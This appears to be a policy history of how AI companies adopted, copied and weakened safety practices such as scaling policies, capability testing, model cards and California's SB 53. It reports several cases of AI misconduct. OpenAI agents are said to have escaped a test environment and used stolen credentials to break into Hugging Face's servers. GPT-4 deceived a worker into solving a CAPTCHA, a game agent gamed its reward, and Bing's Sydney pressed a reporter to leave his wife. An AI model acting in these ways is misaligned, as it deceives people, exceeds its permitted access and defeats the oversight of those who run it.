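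The laboratory also tested Chinese and American models against these lines. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or for dangerous AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed the ones for biological and chemical risks. The structure is so similar to a Western scaling policy that the laboratory is unlikely to have invented it independently. But the case shows that the idea could reach China without a former OpenAI or DeepMind employee bringing it.

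DeepSeek has not published a framework of its own. It released the weights of R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025, and reported safety tests of R1 in the journal *Nature* that September. In those tests, R1 was about as safe as a May 2024 version of GPT-4o without extra protection, and safer with the filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service. Anyone who downloads the weights can run R1 without the filter, so the lower level of safety is the one that matters for preventing attacks.

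DeepSeek published no tests of whether its 2026 V4 model could help with weapons or hacking, speed up AI research, or deceive users. It may have run such tests privately or for the government. The Future of Life Institute's assessment relied on public documents, and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey.

CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Western companies use it to look for danger, and Anthropic includes it in its assessment of cyber risk, where a high score is a warning. Zhipu reported its GLM-5 model's score of 43.2% as a measure of the model's ability. Zhipu evidently has the staff and computers to evaluate dangerous capabilities, but it has no published rule for responding to the results.

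### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded each company in the areas they knew best. A company's overall score is the average across the six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The index doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon.

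| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |
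| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The three companies that employed early safety researchers take the first three places, with an average of about 2.3, while the other six average about 0.75. Part of this gap comes from what the index measures, so it is weaker evidence of the teams' influence than it appears. Companies earn points for dangerous-capability evaluations, scaling policies and research on existential safety, which existential-safety researchers largely invented. The graders come from the same field, so a company whose staff helped invent these practices can be expected to score well.

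The grades for current harms are more useful here, because they depend partly on how models perform in safety tests designed by outsiders. The average gap is almost as wide, about 1.4 points compared with 1.6 overall, but two of the Chinese companies, Zhipu and Alibaba, got a C-, just below the C that OpenAI and DeepMind received. Zhipu and Alibaba both failed on risk assessment, however. This contrast fits the history of Chinese regulation, which requires acceptable output but no tests for catastrophic risks. The grades for current harms also cover privacy, military use and how companies respond to incidents, so they don't measure only the models' behavior either.

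The institute has its own agenda. In 2023 it asked companies to pause AI development, and in October 2025 it organised a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until that can be done safely. Endorsing that call and answering the institute's survey are two of the 37 indicators. But the institute gave Musk's company a failing grade, even though he once donated $10 million to the institute.

The evidence has gaps that matter for the comparison. The researchers couldn't check companies' claims or find out how well they protect their model weights, and each reviewer decided how much each indicator counted. The report also contradicts itself in places. It praises Meta for paying outsiders to find flaws related to catastrophic risk, but according to the evidence its reviewers received, Meta's programme covers only privacy and security.

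A good score also doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards withstood a test that defeated xAI's and Google's.

### What the companies copied, and what they left out

None of these companies is a clean test of a world without early safety teams, because they could read the teams' papers, use their data and hire their former colleagues. For example, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had worked at DeepMind. The companies also faced many of the same governments and customers as the labs with those teams. Several published their models' weights for business reasons, which ruled out structured access whatever their managers thought about safety.

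The wording of the scaling policies suggests copying. Microsoft rates dangers as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels that OpenAI had used in its first Preparedness Framework. Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds", and DeepMind had already introduced "Critical Capability Levels". Both Microsoft and Amazon had good reason to read the earlier documents, though either could have arrived at its wording by chance.

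A practice that companies didn't adopt is more revealing, because by 2025 any company could have copied a scaling policy in a few weeks. A company that still had none lacked either people inside who wanted one or people outside who could insist on it.

Companies without early safety teams adopted several safety practices before governments asked for them. Facebook's researchers were testing chatbots by provoking them by 2021, and even Mistral and DeepSeek published model cards. Meta used human feedback as soon as it built a serious chatbot, and it tested Llama 2 for weapons risks before the Seoul summit. Both practices followed OpenAI's example, though, so they show only that a company could use them without having its own early safety team.

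Companies without early safety teams published their scaling policies after the Seoul summit. METR had three policies to compare in August 2024 and twelve by March 2025, a month after the summit's deadline. The newer policies tended to promise less. Amazon and xAI set conditions for holding back a release but not for stopping development. Conditions for stopping development are what most distinguish a scaling policy from ordinary product safety. Microsoft and Meta did include them, so a company could adopt a strong policy without having employed early safety researchers.

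More thorough tests for dangerous abilities also spread slowly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, reported substantial testing for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Meta had joined them by 2026. The original three had done this work for two years or more, while well-funded competitors with published examples to copy did not follow. This supports the view that dangerous-capability evaluations would have come later and been weaker without the early safety teams.

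Mistral and Zhipu promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but neither had done so by July 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them among six companies that had not published one. Mistral had released its first model in 2023 with no protection against harmful requests, and its leaders have consistently played down catastrophic risk. A public promise was not enough to change a company whose managers didn't believe in the danger and whose government didn't enforce the promise.

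None of the nine companies in the 2026 index reported that independent experts had checked its own tests for dangerous abilities on the flagship model the institute examined. Outsiders ran additional tests at some companies but didn't audit the company's work. That may change soon, because a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

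## Would scandal, customers and law have produced the same practices?

Even without the early safety teams, AI companies would have faced embarrassing failures, demanding customers and governments, any of which can make a company more careful. Microsoft is a useful test of the effect of embarrassment because it had no early safety team and released two chatbots that misbehaved in public.

### Tay and Sydney

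Microsoft withdrew Tay within 16 hours of its launch on Twitter in March 2016. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, calling Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on responsible AI. *Bird’s eye view*, Calcalist's interview with Sarah Bird, who ran the engineering side of that work, credits Tay with the creation of her department.

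Other evidence makes Tay look less important. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Eric Horvitz founded an ethics committee called Aether in 2016. A year later one of its working groups proposed a special review for products that might injure people, affect their legal position or chances in life, or restrict their human rights. The committee helped create Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Horvitz doesn't mention Tay when he tells this history in *Aether Committee*, and the review criteria are better suited to a program that judges loan applications than to a rude chatbot. Scott also had a reason to present Tay as a lesson learned, since he gave his interview the week Microsoft launched a new chatbot in Bing. Tay probably made managers more willing to support work that some of their colleagues already wanted to do.

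Microsoft had prepared the launch of its Bing chatbot much more carefully, red-teaming it and admitting users from a waiting list. But in long conversations Bing took on a character called Sydney, which declared its love for users and tried to persuade the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Microsoft found that problems tended to start in chats of 15 or more questions. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, it then limited users to five exchanges per chat and 50 per day.

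After users complained about the limit, Microsoft soon raised it to six exchanges, said it intended to go higher, and let users choose a more precise or more creative tone. The scandal made Microsoft restrict the product, and its customers then pushed it to relax the restriction.

Microsoft said its own testing would not typically have involved such long chats, an explanation that Thurrott's *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again* called disingenuous. Bird told Calcalist that the technology "was not fully tested until it reached the users". Microsoft did have a way to test at scale, which its paper *The new Bing* (2023) describes. A program played the user, following templates written by experts, and GPT-4 graded the conversations for harmful content. This resembles DeepMind's automated red-teaming from a year earlier, but Microsoft also had an ordinary reason to want it, which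 was to measure the effects of the changes it was making to the product every day.

Microsoft's chatbots Tay and Sydney offended people publicly, and the company tried to prevent similar incidents. Neither incident gave it a reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Managers can imagine a headline about a chatbot that helped a terrorist, so fear of scandal might have led to some tests for weapons risks before anyone was hurt. It is less likely to have led to tests of whether a model would copy itself or deceive its developers, possibilities that few people outside AI safety had thought about in 2022.

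### Customers, courts and insurers

A large customer can insist on precautions before a product is released. Microsoft was one of OpenAI's main investors and built products on its models. In 2023 Microsoft disclosed that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Horvitz describes an internal study of GPT-4 that Microsoft used to advise product teams months before the model became generally available. But OpenAI also had safety staff, so it isn't clear which company wanted the thresholds. Few of OpenAI's other customers had as much bargaining power.

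Courts have mostly dealt with harm to individual users. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the next month. Such cases give companies good reason to make chatbots accurate and protect children.

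Insurers could in principle require safety tests as a condition of cover, as they require sprinklers in a warehouse. Some have avoided the risk instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A company without cover for such claims has to pay for its own mistakes, which may make it more careful, but it has no insurer requiring it to run particular tests.

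Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. There would be no lawsuit after a catastrophe that killed most people, and even after a smaller disaster, a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million. If it cares only about money, it won't spend more than $50 million to remove the danger, even though spending $900 million would prevent $1 billion of expected damage.

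Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it did not believe private companies had adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It had an interest in saying so, since a legal requirement would cost it less than it would cost competitors without a scaling policy, but the arithmetic supports the claim.

### What governments asked for

Governments began making rules for frontier models in 2023. The main American and European measures differ in how much they require and whether anyone can enforce them.

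| Measure | Testing | Safety policy | Reporting | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders before release | No thresholds required | Public reports on models' abilities and limits | Voluntary |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Standards for red-teaming | None required | Red-team results to the government, for the largest models | Revoked in January 2025 |
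| EU AI Act, 2024 | Evaluations, including adversarial tests, for the most capable models | Companies must assess and reduce large-scale risks | Serious incidents to regulators | In force for these models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Detailed procedures, including outside evaluation | Written framework with levels of risk | Reports on each model to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary way to comply with the Act |
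| California's SB 53, September 2025 | No particular test | Published framework | Safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | No particular test | Published framework | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The executive order's definition of red-teaming, quoted in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, covered both "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and misuse, so it combined concerns of AI ethics researchers, security specialists and existential-safety researchers. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first scaling policies the following month, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May. Companies had other reasons to continue, including the promises made in Seoul and the approaching European rules, but these practices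 evidently didn't depend on the order.

The first draft of the EU AI Act, from April 2021, was written before lawmakers were thinking much about frontier labs. It sorted AI systems mainly by their use. The maker of a program for screening job applicants, for example, would have to manage its risks, test it and document how it worked. The draft had no separate rules for models that can do many different things. Legislators added those later, as such models spread. This suggests that European law would have required documentation and some testing even without the early safety teams. It would have required less of a lab whose most dangerous model was not yet a product.

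The 2025 Code of Practice is much closer to a scaling policy. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had become a prominent existential-safety researcher, helped lead its drafting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral's signature matters because the company had ignored its voluntary promise in Seoul to publish a framework. The code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office but doesn't always require them to publish even a summary, so the law may have led Mistral to write one that outsiders can't see.

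### How California came to require a safety framework

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The requirement began with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, an account by a supporter that relies partly on anonymous sources, three groups that co-sponsored the bill supplied many of its details:

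- The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that Dan Hendrycks directs.
- Encode Justice, a youth organisation concerned with AI.
- Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit that contributed a plan for a public computing cluster.

Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears of another Donald Trump presidency* named Hendrycks as one of the bill's chief backers. He had not been on either early safety team, but one of his doctoral advisers at Berkeley was Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of "Concrete Problems".

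SB 1047 would have required developers to write "safety and security protocols" before training a model. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic called these "broadly similar in spirit" to its own scaling policy and to those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic. The bill went further than most of these policies by also requiring outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and by prohibiting the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

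Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill. In August it told Governor Gavin Newsom that legislators had accepted many of them and rejected many others, and that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs (Anthropic, 2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although two of them had helped to create voluntary safety practices, some of which it would have made compulsory. Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them and that regulation should follow from evidence about what AI could do. He also signed several less ambitious AI bills, including one against deepfakes, which were easier for politicians to act on because voters had already seen the harm.

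Newsom then appointed three academics to lead a working group on frontier models. Its June 2025 report recommended more openness about companies' safety practices, a system for reporting incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener used the report as the basis for SB 53, which he had introduced that January. Encode and a branch of the Economic Security Project were again sponsors, and a new group, Secure AI Project, replaced the Center for AI Safety.

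In July, SB 53 still required a "safety and security protocol", the phrase from SB 1047, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, legislators had renamed it a frontier AI framework. The committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists other changes they made to satisfy opponents, including dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $300 million of computing, that would have been $30 million and $90 million.

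The final law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. They include the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its unreleased model weights, and the risks of models that only its staff use. Most of these were already standard parts of a scaling policy. The most important omission is a condition for stopping. The law lets each company decide what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

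The legislators acknowledged in the law itself that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as a best practice, but said that not all of them reported enough. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes supporters who called the bill's demands minimal compared with what companies were doing voluntarily. Anthropic gave the same reason for endorsing it. Supporters had a motive to make the bill sound undemanding and may have understated how much it changed, but the contents of the framework support their claim.

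No public record shows former OpenAI or DeepMind staff drafting the clause. They influenced it mainly through the policies that legislators copied, Anthropic's lobbying, and the evidence that legislators read. The Assembly committee's analysis explains loss of control with Dario Amodei's experiment in which an AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles and hit other boats because this earned more points than finishing the race. It also describes a test by Paul Christiano's non-profit in which GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that a human worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Newsom had asked for evidence, and existential-safety researchers had produced much of what was available.

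The law had other influences too. Before releasing a frontier model, every developer it covers must also publish the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use, much like the contents of a model card from 2018. A system card or model card can satisfy the requirement. Parts of the bill followed a Stanford index of AI companies' transparency, and the working group drew a lesson from tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer.

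SB 53 also imposed requirements that voluntary policies had not. A large developer must follow its own framework and publish its reasons within 30 days of making an important change to it. It must report certain incidents to the state's emergency office, and it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Anthropic argued that companies could no longer quietly abandon their commitments. But a company that faces penalties for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic now has a separate document for complying with the law and describes its scaling policy as voluntary.

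New York's legislators had also modeled the RAISE Act on SB 1047, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The version they passed in 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The two states therefore aren't independent evidence that legislators would have thought of safety frameworks by themselves.

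### Ideas that several groups had at once

Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, so mathematics would have had it even if one of them had not. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Such cases suggest that once the necessary knowledge and a reason to use it exist, somebody will have the idea. But this inference holds only if the inventors worked independently, and two companies that publish similar documents in the same year may employ people who talk to each other.

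Safety documentation passes this test fairly well. Several groups proposed similar formats at about the same time, and no single team was essential, although some of the researchers knew each other. Security red-teaming also passes, because Microsoft and Facebook both adopted it in 2018 for business reasons. Testing for unacceptable output passes too, because Facebook's researchers and Chinese regulators adopted it for quite different purposes.

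There is partial evidence that training language models on human feedback would have developed without the labs' early safety researchers. Böhm and colleagues did it at the same time as OpenAI, but the 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind was already public.

The companies that wrote the first scaling policies had already been exchanging ideas, so the policies' close dates don't show that they were invented independently. Several people may have separately thought of testing models for dangerous abilities, so that idea probably didn't depend on any one person. But they all belonged to the same circle, and nobody outside it is known to have proposed testing whether a chatbot could copy itself and survive on its own.

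## Did the norms hold when they became costly?

By 2023 the leading labs had adopted or promised most of the practices described so far. These practices then began to take up time and computing power and to reduce sales, and the labs kept some of them much more faithfully than others.

### OpenAI's safety board

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board reviewed models before release. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had offered GPT-4 to people in India through Bing before the board evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

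Campbell did not think this model was a significant danger, but AIChief reported that she wanted to "set strong precedents" before the technology became more powerful. OpenAI's staff had given a similar reason for holding back GPT-2 in 2019. Campbell may have known their thinking directly, because *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* refers readers interested in publication norms to someone called Rosie at the Partnership on AI.

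Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a more direct attempt to avoid the board's review. She testified under oath that Sam Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need it, according to AI Directory. The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, since Musk's lawyer accused Altman of releasing that one without a safety review.

Musk's lawyers chose witnesses who would hurt OpenAI, though Campbell also told the court she thought OpenAI's safety work was better than the work at Musk's own company, xAI. Microsoft launched the product in India, so it may bear some of the blame for that episode.

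AIChief lists the Indian launch among the concerns that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned within days, and three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). One of them, Tasha McCauley, testified that the directors had doubted they could trust what Altman told them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Campbell worried the replacements had less experience with safety.

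### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which Jan Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received it. Quartz recounted that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

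OpenAI worded its promise loosely enough to have a partial defence. It offered 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years, or 5% a year if divided equally. If OpenAI's computing power then tripled, that yearly portion would be less than 2% of the new total, which is close to *The New Yorker's* figure. But few people who heard "20%" would have expected so little, and OpenAI would not have repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips if the team had been getting its full share.

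Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved their team into its wider research, according to Goldman (2024). Leike told the remaining staff in his farewell message that he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

OpenAI closed Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team that autumn. One of the team's concerns was that a few companies might control most of the world's AI, which was an awkward subject for OpenAI to fund. The company offered the team's members other jobs, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her continue the work. The Mendocino Voice reports her as saying that the superalignment team ended at the same time, but it had ended several months earlier.

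Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products need a great deal of computing power, but she said the company's mission did not necessarily need it. That disagreement explains much of what happened to the 20%, because a chip running safety experiments can't serve customers at the same time, and OpenAI had far more customers after ChatGPT than it had expected.

### Google's late model card

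The norm tested at Google was documentation, which costs much less than chips. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. It told critics that the release was experimental and that it would publish full documentation when the model was generally available. About three weeks after the release, it published a six-page card, which outside experts complained contained little about tests for dangerous abilities. Google later published a fuller report.

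In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking promises it made in Seoul. The company replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Google's defence has some merit, because nobody expects a company to write a manual for every prototype. But the public could already use this one, and calling a model experimental does not change whether it can help someone make a weapon.

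Google's practice has improved since. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card and a separate report comparing the model with the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework. By July 2026, the AI Safety Index recorded that outside testers had examined Google's flagship model before release. The criticism may have helped, and so may the European rules that took effect in August 2025.

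### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the strictest part of its scaling policy, the commitment to pause by itself if it could not meet its safety standards. Anthropic said that its tests had turned out to be ambiguous, and that governments had done less than it had hoped when it wrote the first version of the policy. It also said that some of the safeguards it would need for more dangerous models, such as protecting the weights from a determined government, were probably beyond any single company.

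Its most important argument was that if Anthropic stopped and others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The world might then be more dangerous than if nobody had paused.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep testing its models, publish regular reports on their risks and set public goals for improving its safeguards. It may still delay a model if it believes it leads the field and the danger is serious. But Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met, much as OpenAI's Charter left OpenAI to decide whether a rival deserved its help.

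Anthropic ended its promise to pause before reaching the point where the promise would have forced it to stop. It therefore never broke the promise, but it also never showed that it would have kept it. The timing makes the promise look weakest in the situation it was meant for, because a commitment to pause is useful only if it lasts until the company would rather not pause.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

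OpenAI, which had been criticised more than Anthropic for neglecting safety, did halt some work that August. In July it had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents used stolen credentials and were looking for information that would help them finish a task, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

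OpenAI then found that a forthcoming model, Astra, was much better than earlier ones at hacking. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on the model and delayed its wider release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The company said it would secure its research environments, do more alignment research, and expand its monitoring of models' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

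This pause is the best evidence that promises to stop had some effect. OpenAI's framework set the threshold that its staff used to justify slowing down. But the pause covered only part of the work, and Astra was public within months. The framework's 2023 version barred further development of any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. OpenAI's later rules allowed development to continue if OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough.

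The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological risks, hacking and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI says these staff report to its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

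Whether that counts as closing the team depends partly on what "closing" means. Specialists may do better work when they sit beside the engineers whose models they assess, but they may also find it harder to object, because their colleagues want to ship the product. It is also less clear who should notice a danger that combines several abilities, such as an AI agent that steals computing power to copy itself, which is both a hacking problem and an autonomy problem.

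### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the end of September 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said in a statement that the three fired researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose what they had done (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

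In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about Astra to the press. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still inventing its rules for the investigation while he worked on it.

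Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. He says that senior colleagues knew about this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. On social media, he wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that its IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

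OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company needs to protect confidential material, and Wang's case could look serious to someone who knew only that an employee had read an executive's email. But OpenAI could have said, without revealing any secrets, which rules the three had broken. Because it didn't, other staff have to guess what they may tell an outside evaluator, which was the researchers' main complaint.

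The custom about how openly to talk to METR was also mostly an unwritten understanding among colleagues, so OpenAI and Korbak may each sincerely believe that they followed the rules. Critics of Anthropic, by contrast, could compare two versions of its scaling policy. The letter asks OpenAI to write its rules down, and to keep Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.

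Wang had ties to OpenAI's original policy team. According to the letter, she was an intern on the policy research team in 2019 and helped write "Toward Trustworthy AI Development". The GPT-2 report from the same year lists a Jasmine Wang at OpenAI as an author, alongside Brundage and Jack Clark. The letter doesn't mention that report, but the name, employer, year and subject all match, so this is almost certainly the Wang who was dismissed. She returned to OpenAI in 2025 after leading a team at the UK AI Security Institute.

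If so, someone who had helped with OpenAI's first staged release lost her job there seven years later in a dispute over handling information. She also coined the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The early team's concerns had therefore spread well beyond the people who first held them, and would remain at the company even if a few researchers left.

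### Anthropic reaches a threshold

Anthropic's revised policy soon faced its own test. The policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which is dangerous because safeguards might not keep up with the models. On 5 November 2026, METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

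Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's estimate suggests that this was an understatement. METR had also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

Outside evaluation worked here in one respect, since METR could contradict a company that had given it access. But readers could check little of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. That reason is plausible, but it would also be convenient for a company with something to hide.

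Under the revised policy, crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the firm "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and cited its decision to drop the commitment to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, as well as some accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster.

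The signatories can't all have wanted the same thing, and accelerationists presumably cared more about hypocrisy than about pausing. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised Anthropic's competitor xAI. Still, the criticism suggests that the commitment to pause had become a norm. Mistral and DeepSeek never promised to pause, and they drew no comparable criticism for it. Making the promise ended up hurting Anthropic's reputation, which may discourage other companies from making one.

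### Why testing lasted and promises to stop didn't

The three labs with early safety teams kept up red-teaming, dangerous-capability tests, system cards and outside evaluation, though sometimes late or with large gaps. Promises to stop became weaker, and OpenAI did not keep its promise of computing power. Four common explanations fit the labs' behaviour to different degrees.

How much a norm demands of a lab explains much of whether it held. A system card takes some staff a few weeks, and the tests behind it also help engineers improve the product. A company that pauses for an unknown length of time could lose its place among the leading labs. But that isn't the full explanation, since Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI delayed Astra. In both cases the company had found a specific danger and could choose how long to wait. Labs seem much more willing to accept a short delay over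 a danger they have found than an open-ended one over a danger they predict.

Competition mostly affects promises to stop. A lab can publish its test results without losing much to a lab that doesn't, but a lab that stops alone may lose its customers and achieve little. Anthropic gave this reason openly. OpenAI had already revised its framework in April 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Each lab can point to the others, so the argument can weaken every lab's rules even if no one has decided that the danger is smaller.

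Hardly any law required testing and documentation before 2025, so the law can't be why these practices lasted until then. The Californian and European rules may be why labs are unlikely to drop them now. But those rules don't require a promise to pause, so they protect the practices that had already proved easiest to keep.

The departure of safety advocates only partly explains why the norms weakened, since some advocates were still at the labs when it happened. The superalignment team was short of chips while Leike and Sutskever still ran it, and its lack of resources was probably one reason they left. At Anthropic, people who had helped create the commitment to pause were still there when the company dropped it, and Karnofsky defended the change. Google published its model card late even though Shane Legg was still at DeepMind.

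Whether outsiders can see a breach also matters. Critics noticed Google's missing model card almost immediately. OpenAI's failure to give the team the promised computing power became public ten months after the promise, once the team's leaders had resigned and people who knew its work had talked to reporters. If OpenAI had published each quarter how much computing power the team used, it would have had to keep the promise, renegotiate it in public or be seen breaking it.

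### Is revising a rule the same as abandoning it?

Defenders of Anthropic's revision say that a company should change a rule that experience has shown to be bad. The first scaling policy was an experiment by people who had never run its tests on models this capable. Without a revision, the company would still be following guesses from 2023 in 2026. The old rules also led staff to argue over whether a model had crossed a threshold nobody could locate, when they could have been improving its safeguards. Anthropic also announced and explained the change, whereas OpenAI never announced that it was giving the superalignment team less than people expected.

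This argument is persuasive about the tests. Anthropic's large trial on biological weapons had been inconclusive, which is a good reason to rewrite a threshold or to report a range of risk instead of a pass or fail.

Anthropic's argument is much less persuasive about competitors, because under its first policy the risks they posed were not an acceptable excuse. Anthropic could answer that it had expected governments to follow with rules for every company, and that by 2026 they had not. That is a real change in circumstances, but a promise to act alone is needed mainly when governments fail to act, so their failure is an odd reason to withdraw it.

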